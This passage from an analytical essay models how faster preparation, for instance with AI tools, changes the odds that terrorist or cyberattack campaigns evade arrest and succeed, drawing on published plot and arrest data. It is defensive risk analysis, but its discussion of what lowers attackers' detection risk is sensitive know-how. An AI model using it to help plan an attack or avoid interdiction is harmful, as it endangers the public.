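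Uncertainty about durations shrinks the saving further. If each strand is equally likely to take two months or six, each takes four on average, but finishing both takes five on average because the slower strand sets the finishing date. A tool that reliably finishes one strand in two months saves an average of two months of work but brings the average finishing date forward by only one. Wyss and Hendrickson, of Sandia National Laboratories, criticise a related shortcut in the design of physical barriers, where analysts have traditionally added up task times with little regard for uncertainty, complexity or the loss of efficiency over a long sequence of tasks.

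Finishing a task off the critical path sooner can still reduce H, even though the end date doesn't change, if the task carries a risk of its own while it is under way. If the four-month strand adds 0.05 a month to the hazard, finishing it in two months removes 0.10 from H and multiplies survival by about 1.1.

Fixed waits, such as those for deliveries, growth and approvals, also limit the saving because faster work doesn't shorten them. If F is the time spent on these waits and W is the time spent on work that can speed up, a campaign whose work goes k times as fast takes F + W/k. A twelve-month campaign with six months of waiting takes nine months when the work goes twice as fast, which gives 63% survival at a hazard of 5% a month. Even with instant work, it would take six months, and survival could not exceed 74%.

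An intruder may also need to hold a computer system for a set period. *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (Carter, Okhravi and Riordan, 2014) gives the example of an attacker who can crash a satellite only after controlling its system continuously for a given time. Faster preparation does not shorten that time, and any interruption restarts it. The paper simulates a defender who keeps moving an application between operating systems, against an attacker who needs control for three intervals in a row. The attacker succeeded in 2% of trials when the defender chose systems as unlike one another as possible, compared with 79% when the defender chose at random. In a separate experiment, adding more systems helped the defender only against attackers who needed control for a long time. It helped quick attackers, because one vulnerable system was enough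 for them.

When an attack is possible only at certain times, the benefit of saving months of work depends on whether the attackers can act at an earlier one. Suppose those times are the ends of months 6, 12, 18 and so on, and waiting is as risky as working. Cutting the work from eleven months to seven doesn't help the attackers, since they still have to wait for month 12. Cutting it from thirteen months to eleven brings the attack forward by six months and raises survival from 40% to 54%. Over many groups that start at arbitrary times, these cases average out, and the overall success ratio is exactly what it would be if attacks were possible at any time. For a single known date, such as a public event, the saving only turns working months into waiting months, which helps attackers to the extent that waiting is safer.

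### Risk attached to acts

Some risks do not depend on time at all. An approach to a stranger who might report it is about as dangerous in a two-month campaign as in a two-year one. Such a risk is action-bound, while a risk that grows with each day the campaign runs is time-bound. If a campaign requires n risky acts, and each has a probability q of ending it, then

S = exp(-hT)(1 - q)^n

Here q is a probability per act rather than per month. Faster work reduces T and leaves the second factor alone.

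The twelve-month campaign with a 54% chance of lasting had a cumulative hazard of 0.62. Suppose half of this comes from six acts with a 5% risk each, and the other half from a time-bound risk of about 2.5% a month. Each half alone would leave 74% of campaigns running, and 0.74 × 0.74 is about 54%. Halving the campaign's length raises the time-bound factor to 86% and leaves the other at 74%, so survival rises to 63%. It would rise to 74% if all the risk were time-bound. With the risk split this way, survival could not exceed 74% even if the work were instant, and dropping one risky act lowers the cumulative hazard about as much as saving two months.

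Lohn's formula for layered defences covers time-bound risk. Lohn also describes an action-bound strategy called Blockade, in which each barrier has a fixed chance of failing. The attacker's chance of passing all the barriers is the product of those chances, however long it takes. Lohn adds a factor for barriers that tend to fail together, and models of campaigns need the same correction. If the six acts are risky for independent reasons, 74% of campaigns get through them. If all six depend on one weakness that either gives the group away the first time or never does, 95% get through.

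The best evidence on how much of the risk is action-bound comes from START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016). It covers 504 US plots from 1980 to 2015, but has the number of acts for only 342 and the length of planning for only 262.

| Known preparatory acts | Successful | Length of planning | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 68% | 0–21 days | 83% |
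| 3–5 | 61% | 22–90 days | 66% |
| 6–10 | 54% | 91–120 days | 38% |
| More than 10 | 23% | Over 120 days | 60% |

The success rate falls steadily as the number of acts rises. Calculated from the midpoint of each bracket, it falls by about 3% of its value for each extra act up to about eight, and then more steeply. The success rate varies irregularly with plot length, although the 38% figure is based on only 16 plots. In Smith and colleagues' later, overlapping data, the success rate is 76% for plots planned in up to twenty days and between 47% and 49% in every longer bracket, including plots that took more than nine months. A constant time-bound hazard high enough to explain the drop after twenty days would leave fewer than 10% of the longest plots successful.

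This apparently strong support for action-bound risk depends on a count of acts that has a serious flaw. The count includes only acts that investigators found, most of which appear in indictments as charges or as steps in a conspiracy. Police who watch a plot for months and then break it up will probably record more acts than police who reconstruct a successful attack afterwards. Part of the link may therefore exist because failure raises the number of known acts. The 3% also includes technical failures.

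The groups also differ in what they attempt. Of the least sophisticated incidents, 15% involved six or more known acts and 21% failed, compared with 56% and 49% of the most sophisticated. Half the environmental plots, which were mostly simple, took twenty days or less, so short plots may succeed more often largely because they are simple. In *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes*, Klein, Gruenewald and Smith (2016) partly avoid this problem by studying only far-right incidents, and they also find that success is associated with fewer preparatory acts. But their data come from the same database, so unrecorded acts are still a problem.

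These records justify including action-bound risk in a model but aren't enough to determine its share of H, so an analyst can try several values. In the 54% example, the survival probability after halving the time is 74% if none of H is action-bound and 54% if all of it is. Each additional quarter of H that is action-bound lowers the probability by about five percentage points.

The lag between detection and interdiction favours short campaigns when risk is time-bound, and it can make even action-bound risk depend on speed. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a training text on guarding nuclear sites, uses the term critical detection point for the last place on the intruders' route where detection still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Suppose a twelve-month campaign involves six acts, in months 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, each with a 5% risk of detection, and the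 authorities need four months to respond. Only the first four acts can lead to interdiction in time, so 81% of campaigns survive. If the attackers work twice as fast, only the first two acts can, and 90% survive. Without the lag, 74% would survive at either speed.

### When faster work is more visible

Working faster may mean more messages, more purchases in a short period or more people. If working k times as fast multiplies the hazard by m, the cumulative hazard changes from H to mH/k, so speed helps only if m is smaller than k. For the campaign with 54% survival, doubling the speed gives a survival of 74% if the hazard stays the same, 63% if it rises by half, 54% if it doubles and 40% if it triples.

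The 63% matches the result when half the risk is action-bound, because the two cases are the same calculation. Doing the same acts in half the time doubles the monthly risk from those acts. An analyst who has already counted the acts in (1 - q)^n should not also raise h for them. Only the extra risk that haste creates, for example through carelessness or conspicuous behaviour, belongs in m.

The break-even is lower when part of the campaign can't speed up. In the campaign with six months of fixed waits, doubling the speed of the work shortens the campaign from twelve months to nine. If haste makes the group more visible during the waits too, a one-third increase in the hazard cancels the gain. Speeding up one phase can also raise the hazard in another. In the two-phase example, halving the quiet phase removes 0.04 from H. If the extra helpers who made this possible stay on and raise the hazard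 in the exposed phase from 0.10 to 0.11 a month, they add 0.04 back.

There is little evidence on the size of m. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, a summary of research on the networks behind 11 attacks, reports that members became more connected as the year of the attack approached. It describes a trade-off between efficient communication and security against disruption. The finding fits the idea that intense work is more exposed, but all 11 networks got as far as an attack, so we can't tell from them how many other networks exited because of their extra connections.

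In a more telling comparison, Smith and colleagues found that about 76% of the plots linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda took more than 95 days to plan, compared with 19% of those by Islamic State supporters. The faster plots were also less sophisticated on average, which should have helped them, yet both kinds failed 75% of the time. One explanation is that most of the risk came from the plotters' acts rather than the time they took, since 62% of the Islamic State plots involved six or more known acts, against 56% of the others. Another is that the authorities were watching Islamic State supporters more closely, which would raise the hazard even if haste had no effect. With only 48 Islamic State plots, many of them still before the courts, the comparison can't separate these explanations, but it does give a reason to doubt that saving a lot of time automatically makes a plot much more likely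 to succeed.

Moving faster can also make a group less visible. A group that gets an answer at once may not need to ask several people, in which case m is below 1 and n may fall too. Defenders may also speed up, and a model can treat this as a further increase in m.

### What attackers do with the freed time

All these calculations assume that attackers who finish the work sooner attack sooner. They might instead use the saved months to do the work better, attract less attention or prepare a more ambitious attack. The table compares these choices for the twelve-month campaign with a 5% monthly risk, a 30% chance of technical success and a tool that halves the time needed. It treats all the risk as time-bound, and the changes in h and p are illustrative.

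| Use of the freed time | T (months) | Monthly exit risk | S | p | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 12 | 5% | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Finish early | 6 | 5% | 74% | 30% | 22% |
| Improve the work | 12 | 5% | 54% | 51% | 28% |
| Work more discreetly | 12 | 2.5% | 74% | 30% | 22% |
| Aim higher | 12 | 5% | 54% | 20% | 11% |

The 51% for improving the work comes from a model by Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*. They assume that each step of an attack has a constant rate of succeeding while the attacker keeps trying. If one round of work succeeds 30% of the time, two rounds succeed 1 - 0.7², or 51%, of the time. They note that under this assumption an attacker with enough time always succeeds. That is reasonable when failure is bad luck, but if the group lacks an essential skill, its chance of success stays at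 30% however many months it adds. To do better than finishing early, the group has to use the six months to raise that chance above 41%.

Discretion leaves T alone and lowers h, and it has to halve the hazard to match the benefit of halving the time.

The group can use each of the six months either to finish earlier or to do extra work, but not both. If it spends three on extra work and saves three, it has a 26% chance of success under the same assumptions. Combining the 74% survival of finishing six months early with the 51% technical success of six months of extra work gives 37%, but this would be a common mistake because it counts the same months twice.

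Aiming higher is the hardest choice to assess, because the chance of success can fall while the danger grows. In the table, the group takes on a project that would have needed 24 months without the tool and that succeeds only 20% of the time if the group lasts. The group's chance of success drops from 16% to 11%, although the same project would have had only a 6% chance without the tool. If a success would do more than one and a half times the damage of the original plan, the expected harm is higher than before. An assessment based only on the chance of success would count the tool as an improvement in safety.

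A more ambitious project may also require a larger number of risky acts, which the table leaves out. Smith and colleagues found that 41% of the most sophisticated incidents took more than 285 days to plan, compared with 9% of the least sophisticated. Some attackers may therefore prefer modest plans. START suggests that the high failure rate of elaborate plots may explain why many terrorists have moved towards simpler attacks on softer targets. This is a reason to calculate the early-finish case first and treat a more ambitious project as a separate scenario with its own T, n, p and damage.

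Attackers who can run several campaigns may start another one. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that AI was mainly increasing the speed and scale of cyberattacks, rather than enabling breakthrough capabilities. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far weaker than current models, so their result is weak evidence about capabilities now. In the model, greater scale raises the number of campaigns but leaves each one's survival probability unchanged, unless the attackers run so many at once that one arrest or detection exposes the rest.

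## Choosing how risk changes over time and between attackers

Most of the calculations so far have used one hazard for every month and every attacker, and both simplifications affect the answer. If an analyst knows only that 54% of campaigns last twelve months, the share lasting six months could be anything from 54%, if every exit comes in the first half, to 100%, if every exit comes in the second. A constant hazard gives 74%, but the analyst needs to justify assuming one.

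### Constant, rising and falling hazards

A constant hazard makes sense if most exits come from events unrelated to how long the campaign has run, such as a routine traffic stop. It also needs only one number, which is largely why Ord started with it when modeling AI agents.

The hazard may instead rise, because traces and suspicion accumulate. Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers (2012), in *How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest?*, studied 4,430 serial offenders who had left DNA at two or more Dutch crime scenes. Each further crime raised the hazard of arrest by 19%, so four more crimes doubled it. They explain this by arguing that every unsolved crime could still be solved, and these chances add up. But the study counts only crimes where police found DNA. Offenders who often leave DNA will have longer recorded series and be easier to identify, so part of the 19% may come from carelessness.

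The main argument for a falling hazard is that careless groups are caught early and half-hearted ones give up early. Those that remain may also learn from experience.

The Weibull model covers all three cases with one extra number, the shape parameter a. Its cumulative hazard is H(t) = (t/b)^a, where b is the time at which H reaches 1. The hazard is constant if a = 1, rises if a is above 1 and falls if a is below 1. Halving the required duration divides H by 2^a. Starting from 54% survival at twelve months, this gives:

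| Shape a | Hazard | Share of H in first 6 months | Survival, 6 months | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 71% | 65% | 1.20 |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 74% | 1.36 |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to time | 25% | 86% | 1.59 |

With a = 0.5, 16% of campaigns exit in the first month, but under 3% of those still running exit in the twelfth. With a = 2, 0.4% exit in the first month and 9% of those still running exit in the twelfth. A shorter campaign avoids the later months, so attackers gain most from speed when the risk of exit is highest in those months. The earlier formulas for the success ratio and the peak gain still work if k^a replaces k. Doubling the speed therefore has the effect of a fourfold speed-up in those formulas when a = 2, but only a 1.4-fold one when a = 0.5.

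The 86% in the last row assumes that the risk depends on calendar time. If a group leaves one trace a day, and investigators are equally likely to find any given trace on any later day, the hazard rises in proportion to time (a = 2). But if the traces come from particular acts, a group that works twice as fast leaves the same number of traces, each exposed for half as long. H is then halved rather than quartered, and survival rises to 74%, as it does with a constant hazard. H is also halved for any other hazard that depends only on how far the work has progressed. Lammers and colleagues' finding is about the number of crimes, so even at face value it is better evidence for the 74% than for the 86%.

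Different exits may also have different shapes. In the earlier example of competing exits, interdiction contributed 0.36 to H over twelve months, abandonment 0.18 and defection 0.06. If interdiction has a = 2, abandonment has a = 0.5 and defection is constant, halving the campaign to six months reduces H from 0.60 to 0.25. Survival rises from 55% to 78%, compared with 74% if all three are constant. The total hazard in this example first falls and then rises. A single Weibull curve cannot reproduce that pattern, or a rate that rises and then levels off, as in the curve Kaplan fitted to plot durations. A hazard with a few flat steps is a better choice when the risk jumps at particular moments, as Liu and colleagues assume it does for websites when someone releases a new exploit.

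### How differences between attackers produce a falling hazard

The hazard for a population can fall even if no group's hazard does. Suppose half of all attackers are careful, with a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, and half are careless, with a constant hazard of 0.20 a month (about an 18% chance of dropping out each month).

| Time since start | Campaigns still running | Careless share of those | Average hazard per month |
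|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 0.105 |
| 6 months | 62% | 24% | 0.056 |
| 12 months | 49% | 9% | 0.028 |

The average hazard falls by almost three-quarters in a year because the careless groups drop out and the careful ones remain. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate may decline because each person's risk does, or because there are two kinds of people, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant risk.

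Ord (2023) uses the same mechanism in *The Lindy Effect* to explain why things that have already lasted a long time often last longer still. In the example, a new campaign has a 62% chance of lasting six months, while one that has already run for a year has an 88% chance of lasting another six. The average hazard falls over time, but it cannot fall below that of the most careful group, which here is 0.01 a month.

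A mix of groups can also hide a rising hazard. Suppose 52% of groups face no risk of exit, and the other 48% face a hazard that rises in proportion to time, leaving 45% of them running after six months and 4% after twelve. Overall survival is then 74% at six months and 54% at twelve, the same figures as if every group had a constant 5% monthly risk of exit.

In a well-known case, engineers could separate the two explanations because machines can fail more than once. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's work on the times between failures in a set of aircraft. Each plane's record was consistent with a constant failure rate, and the rates differed between planes. The pooled data nevertheless showed a falling rate, as though the planes improved with use.

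Most plotters are arrested only once. Balan and Putter (2019) explain in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* that, with one event per individual, hidden differences between individuals can leave the same pattern in the data as effects that change over time. In their simulations, tests often indicated one when the other was present if each individual or cluster had only a few events. This happened less often with more events. Hacking groups that each run many intrusions are therefore a more promising subject than terrorist cells.

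Economists face this problem with unemployment, because people who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in the next month. In *The Composition of Wage Differentials between Migrants and Natives* (2013), a Weibull model appeared to show that the chance of leaving unemployment depended on how long a person had been out of work. Once the model allowed for hidden differences between people, the shape parameter a no longer differed significantly from 1, the value at which that chance stays constant over time. Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, compared American workers who had received more than two months' notice of a layoff with those who had received one to two months, and found that both explanations played a part. Workers with longer notice were more likely to find work in the first twelve weeks and less likely to do so afterwards, which suggests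 that the most employable had already left the group. Bhagia attributes about a quarter of the decline in the exit rate over the first five months to this sorting. After that, each person's chances rose and then levelled off, while the average for those still unemployed kept falling.

A similar test for attackers would need two comparable populations, one of which lost many groups early for a reason that did not affect the survivors' later risk. Such a pair will be hard to find, but if the population with the early losses had a lower hazard later, that would suggest that groups differ in their risk of dropping out.

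Halving the duration of every campaign has the same total effect under either explanation, because the effect depends only on the share of old campaigns still running at six months. The explanation matters more if a tool reaches only some attackers. In the first example, halving the duration raises survival from 89% to 94% for careful groups and from 9% to 30% for careless ones.

### Why a mix gains less from speed

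Halving the duration in the first example from twelve months to six raises overall survival from 49% to 62%, a ratio of 1.27. If every attacker had the same constant hazard and 49% lasted twelve months, 70% would last six, a ratio of 1.43. The mixed population gains less because many of its twelve-month survivors are careful groups, whose risk was already low.

This is true of every such mix. Let X be an attacker's chance of lasting half the required duration, exp(-hT/2). With a constant hazard, the attacker's chance of lasting the whole duration is X². Averaging over all attackers gives

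S(T/2) = E[X] and S(T) = E[X²]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (E[XY])² can never exceed E[X²] × E[Y²]. Setting Y = 1 gives (E[X])² ≤ E[X²], and therefore

S(T/2) ≤ √S(T)

The right-hand side is the survival probability of a uniform population after halving. The two sides are equal only if X is the same for every attacker, so for a given baseline survival, any variation in X reduces the gain.

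The size of the reduction depends on the variance of X, which is E[X²] - (E[X])². In the example, X is 0.94 for careful groups and 0.30 for careless ones, so the variance is 0.103. Subtracting this from 0.489 leaves 0.386, and the square root is 62%. In the extreme case, some groups face no risk and all the others exit on the first day, so working faster gains nothing.

For other speed-ups, the corresponding limit is S(T/k) ≤ S(T)^(1/k). Statisticians often describe such a population by giving each member a multiplier, called frailty, on a shared hazard. *Long-Term Dagum-PVF Frailty Regression Model* (2023) gives the standard result, S(t) = E[exp(-zH(t))], where z is the frailty and H is the shared cumulative hazard. If the shared hazard is Weibull, k^a replaces k in the limit.

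Successful attacks may increase less than survival does. If careful groups have a 30% chance of technical success and careless ones 10%, the overall chance of success rises only from 13.8% to 15.6%, a ratio of 1.14.

### Uncertainty about the hazard

Now suppose all attackers face the same constant hazard, but the analyst does not know its value. If 0.01 and 0.20 a month seem equally likely, the expected survival probability is again 49% at twelve months and 62% at six. Although the attackers' actual risk stays constant, Ord shows that uncertainty about it makes the analyst's effective hazard fall over time, because each month of survival is evidence against the higher values.

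The analyst should therefore average the survival probabilities, not the hazards. If every hazard from 0 to 0.20 a month is equally likely, expected survival is 58% at six months and 38% at twelve, a success ratio of 1.54. Using only the middle hazard, 0.10, gives 55% and 30%, a ratio of 1.82.

A real mix of careful and careless attackers can have very different consequences from uncertainty about which type they all are, even though the averages are the same. If 100 campaigns start and half are careful, close to 49 will last a year. If all 100 share the same hazard, which is equally likely to be that of a careful or a careless attacker, the expected number is still 49, but the actual number will be about 89 or about 9. An assessment that reports only the average will hide this difference.

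The two cases also differ when the analyst starts from a count of past attacks. With a real mix of hazards, halving the length of every campaign multiplies the expected number of completed attacks by 1.27. With an unknown common hazard, the multiplier is 1.06 if the hazard is 0.01 and 3.32 if it is 0.20. If the analyst does not know how many campaigns began, the count of attacks does not help decide between the two hazards, and the expected multiplier is the average, 2.19. Uncertainty raises the expected increase here because a high hazard would mean that many unseen campaigns had been failing. An analyst who knows how many campaigns began should use 1.27, the ratio of the expected survival probabilities.

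### When the required duration varies

The required duration T may also vary between campaigns, or the analyst may not know it. The probability of survival is then E[exp(-hT)], the average of exp(-hT) over the possible values of T. The table assumes that hT averages 1 before the change, that T follows a gamma distribution where it varies, and that the new tool halves the required duration of every campaign.

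| Standard deviation of T | Survival before | Survival after halving | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (fixed duration) | 37% | 61% | 1.65 |
| Half the mean | 41% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Equal to the mean (exponential) | 50% | 67% | 1.33 |

The exponential row uses the formula from Kaplan's queueing model, 1/(1 + H). The same formula applies if T is fixed and the hazard is uncertain, with an exponential distribution. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies it to delayed rewards. Someone unsure how quickly a promised reward might be lost should discount it with this formula rather than exponentially.

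Variation in T raises survival at both durations, because survival rises more in short campaigns than it falls in long ones, but it lowers the ratio, as in Kaplan's example. Part of the drop from 1.65 to 1.33 comes from the higher starting point. With a fixed duration, survival that started at 50% would rise to 71%, a ratio of 1.41. The remaining drop, from 1.41 to 1.33, is the Cauchy-Schwarz effect.

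That proof uses only the product hT, so it holds whether h, T or both vary. Differences in hazard and duration can also offset each other. If careful groups face a hazard of 0.03 a month and take eighteen months, while careless ones face 0.07 and take six, their cumulative hazards are 0.54 and 0.42, and the simple formula is almost exact despite the differences between the groups. If the careless groups are also the slow ones, the cumulative hazards are 1.26 for them and 0.18 for the careful groups, and the formula overstates the gain.

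### Choosing a shape when the data are thin

The best remedy is to estimate survival directly at both the old and the new duration, because the shape of the curve between them then doesn't matter. Data on how long people persist with difficult projects could help estimate abandonment, and the distribution of dwell times could help estimate detection.

The shape can rarely be determined from a small sample. With complete records of 30 campaigns and a true six-month survival of 74%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 percentage points. That range includes the 65%, 74% and 86% in the Weibull table.

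Research on AI agents shows how different curves can fit the same data. Hamilton (2026) compared a Weibull curve with the S-shaped logistic curve that METR, a research organisation, uses to relate AI models' success to the length of software tasks. Each curve fitted better for seven of the fourteen models. The curves are nearly the same at middling success rates, but Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the longest task a model can complete 99% of the time at a twentieth of the length the logistic curve gives. Hamilton estimated *a* at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. These values are a poor guide to attackers because they describe success on tasks of different lengths and difficulties, not the risk of arrest.

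Curves for attackers diverge in the same way. The three Weibull curves that all show 54% survival at twelve months show 84%, 95% and 99.6% at one month, and 42%, 29% and 9% at two years. Analysts should therefore measure survival as close as possible to the durations they are comparing.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is a good example of how to report this kind of uncertainty. It applies eleven alternative curves and methods to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the best-performing model. The estimated task length for 50% success varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the length for 80% success by a factor of 2. METR tested the curves by leaving out whole families of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. Several curves, including the Weibull, did about equally well, but the best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model.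 Estimating a separate slope for each model added noise that outweighed the benefit. Analysts with a few dozen attack plots should likewise be cautious about fitting a separate shape to each kind of attacker. METR also judged that the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve, and the choice of cases may well matter more for attack plots too.

Without better evidence, it is reasonable to calculate the gain with both a constant hazard and a falling one, such as the hazard produced by a = 0.5 or by a plausible mix of attackers. For a given baseline survival, the constant hazard gives the largest gain unless the population's hazard rises with time. I expect attackers to differ enough that the true gain is usually lower.

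Analysts can overstate the gain in several ways. The table shows each of the other models applied to the mix of careful and careless attackers.

| Model | Survival, 12 months | Survival, 6 months | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mix | 49% | 62% | 1.27 |
| Constant hazard, matched at 12 months | 49% | 70% | 1.43 |
| Constant hazard, matched at 6 months | 39% | 62% | 1.61 |
| Rising hazard (a = 2), matched at 12 months | 49% | 84% | 1.71 |
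| Constant hazard, average of the two groups | 28% | 53% | 1.88 |

Averaging the two hazards gives the worst result, although it may seem the most natural way to summarise the population. The opposite mistake, assuming a falling hazard when the true one is constant or rising, understates the gain. This matters most when the risk rises over calendar time, in which case the assessment should also include a rising hazard.

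## Estimating the risk of arrest from records of terrorist plots

A hazard model must specify how high the hazard is as well as how it changes over time. For interdiction, the best public evidence on its height comes from American court records, which date many of the plotters' acts and their arrests. Kaplan's study of jihadist plots, which supplied the start dates discussed earlier, uses such records to estimate how long plots last. An analyst still has to convert that estimate into a hazard of arrest.

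### How long the plots ran

Kaplan collected records of 35 terrorist plots that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Arrests ended 28 of them, and the other seven reached an attack or an attempt. Thirty of the 35 plots have both an earliest and a latest plausible start date.

A simple average of the plot lengths in these data would be biased because the start dates are uncertain and some plots are missing. The uncertain start dates mean that an analyst knows each plot's length only within limits (censoring). The missing plots are those that ended outside the study period (truncation).

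To deal with censoring, Kaplan assumed that the true start was equally likely to be any day between the two limits. Let R(x) be the share of plots that last more than x days. It differs from the survival probability S because an attack also ends a plot. The Fort Dix plot lasted between 269 and 489 days, so its contribution to the estimate is R(269) - R(489), the chance that a plot's length falls in that range. On Kaplan's final curve, 41% of plots last more than 269 days and 12% last more than 489, so this chance is a little under 29%.

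A plot against a New York synagogue shows why truncation matters. It began between October 2010 and April 2011 and ended in May 2011. The study closed at the end of June, so on the same curve a plot that began in those months had only about a 35% chance of ending in time to enter the sample. Kaplan divides each plot's contribution by its chance of ending in time. Without this correction, the short plots from the final months would look typical, because longer plots that began at the same time had not ended when the study closed.

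Multiplying the results for all 30 plots gives the likelihood, and Kaplan chose the values that make it as large as possible. Four kinds of curve gave almost the same mean:

| Curve | Mean length (days) | Standard error | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant rate) | 282 | 64 | -192.0 |
| Two phases | 271 | 44 | -188.3 |
| Two phases of equal average length | 270 | 41 | -188.4 |
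| No assumed shape | 268 | 43 | -181.7 |

The two-phase curves treat a plot as one stretch of work followed by another, each with a constant rate of ending. Kaplan reasons that plotters first settle on a target and a method, then arrange and carry out the attack. The two-phase curve fits significantly better than the exponential (p = 0.006). Making the phases equal barely worsens the fit and removes a parameter, while the curve with no assumed shape scores better but needs 13 parameters. Kaplan therefore adopted the equal phases, which give a mean plot duration of 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days.

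On that curve, 2% of plots end in the first month, and 14% of those still running after nine months end in the tenth. Part of this rise may come from how Kaplan selected plots. He dropped cases without a sufficiently specific plan to attack Americans, and a group that police arrest after two weeks is less likely to have one. If those early arrests are missing, the curve understates the risk of arrest early in a plot.

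### From plot length to a hazard of arrest

The 270 days are the time to an arrest or an attack, whichever came first. Because arrests cut most of these plots short and attacks ended the rest, the figure does not measure how long a plot takes to carry out or how long police need to catch one.

The hazard of arrest is the number of arrests divided by the total time during which police could have made them. The 35 plots lasted about 0.74 years on average, or 25.9 years in all, and 28 of them (80%) ended in arrest. This gives a hazard of about 1.08 a year, which corresponds to a monthly exit probability of 8.6%.

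At that constant rate, 34% of plots that need a year would avoid arrest, compared with 58% of those that need six months, a success ratio of 1.7. With only 28 arrests, the 95% interval for the hazard is wide, from about 0.7 to 1.6 a year, even before allowing for the uncertain start dates.

The rising curve makes speed look more valuable. If arrests account for 80% of the endings at every age, the curve gives a survival rate of 33% at twelve months and 67% at six, a ratio of 2.1. As with any rising hazard, this comparison holds only if the risk depends on the time elapsed. If the risk depends on how far the work has progressed, doubling the speed raises survival from 33% to 57%.

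Kaplan wanted the durations in order to estimate how many plots are under way at any time. If plots begin at a steady rate, the average number in progress is that rate times their average length, by Little's law. Thirty plots in 9.8 years is 3.06 a year, which gives 2.26 in progress, or 2.64 after scaling up for the five plots without start dates. Dividing the 2.86 plots that police ended per year by the 2.64 in progress gives the hazard, again 1.08. An agency with a reliable estimate of the number of active plots could calculate the hazard this way without dating any of them, but if it counts only the plots it has found, the result will be too high.

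### How missing plots and stings distort the figure

The estimate depends heavily on which plots are in the sample. The table shows four changes to the sample, using invented numbers. The last two columns assume that arrest is the only risk.

| Sample | Arrests | Total years of plotting | Hazard per year | Chance of no arrest in a year | Success ratio if a year's work takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
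| As recorded | 28 | 25.9 | 1.08 | 34% | 1.7 |
| Add 35 plots that fizzled out | 28 | 51.8 | 0.54 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Add 20 plots that police stopped after three months | 48 | 30.9 | 1.55 | 21% | 2.2 |
| Remove 14 plots that stings created | 14 | 15.5 | 0.90 | 41% | 1.6 |
| Treat 14 sting plots as over halfway through | 28 | 20.7 | 1.35 | 26% | 2.0 |

Kaplan's sample leaves out plots that their members abandoned, although police could have arrested these members too. If abandoned plots were as numerous as recorded ones and lasted as long on average, the true hazard of arrest would be half the estimate.

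Omitting early arrests, by contrast, lowers the estimated hazard of arrest. Kaplan left out the many defendants whose charges had no link to a specific plot, and some of them may have been future attackers who were arrested before they had chosen a target. Including them would have added many arrests but little plotting time.

Stings can bias the estimated hazard of arrest in either direction. In the Fort Dix case, one of the plotters toured the base with a cooperating witness in August 2006, almost nine months before the arrests. If the authorities already controlled the outcome by then, counting the plot as active until the arrests exaggerates how long it was a threat and makes the hazard too low. Other plots might never have existed without an informant's encouragement. They are better evidence of who responds to such encouragement than of how quickly police find a plot already under way.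 Removing them lowers the hazard, because they all ended in arrest.

The estimated hazard of arrest in these cases is roughly 0.5 to 1.6 a year. The range applies to jihadists in the United States in a single decade. Kaplan notes that most of them were disaffected individuals acting on their own initiative. The range is weak evidence about trained or government-backed teams.

### Longer records of individual terrorists

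The American Terrorism Study covers more people over a longer period. In *The Longevity of American Terrorists*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues used it to measure something different, the time from each person's first known preparatory act to the arrest that ended their activity. They had both dates for 346 of the 693 indicted people with links to a planned or completed attack. The median was 15.9 months and the mean was 32.4 months, because a quarter of the sample lasted more than three years. The mean was therefore about twice the median, whereas under a constant hazard it would be only 1.44 times the median. A mix of careful and careless people would produce this long tail.

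Dividing one by the mean gives a hazard of arrest of about 0.38 a year, roughly a third of the figure from Kaplan's plots. Much of the gap probably arises because the measured time continues after an attack. Someone who carries out a bombing in the first year and avoids arrest until the fifth counts as having lasted five years, although the campaign ended after one. A person who joins several attacks also has a single long span rather than several short ones. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk of arrest during preparation.

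The most striking result is a fall over time. Smith and colleagues grouped people by which of the US attorney general's guidelines for FBI terrorism investigations were in force when each person began.

| Guidelines issued under | People | Median days to arrest | Mean days to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Levi (from 1976) | 22 | 2,888 | 2,230 |
| William French Smith (from 1983) | 244 | 548 | 1,067 |
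| John Ashcroft (after September 2001) | 37 | 338 | 561 |
| Michael Mukasey (attorney general 2007–2009) | 39 | 99 | 142 |

(The study at one point calls the first two means medians.) Smith and colleagues suggest that broader investigative powers shortened terrorists' careers. If the fall from 2,230 days to 142 is read as a change in hazard, the risk of arrest would have risen almost sixteenfold.

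Truncation exaggerates this fall. The data end in 2015 and include only people whom the authorities had caught by then. The sample therefore leaves out anyone who began in 2013 and was still active at the end of 2015, but includes people who began on the same day and lasted three months. People who began between 2011 and 2015 lasted 96 days on average, but the data could not record more than five years for any of them, or more than one year for those who began in 2015.

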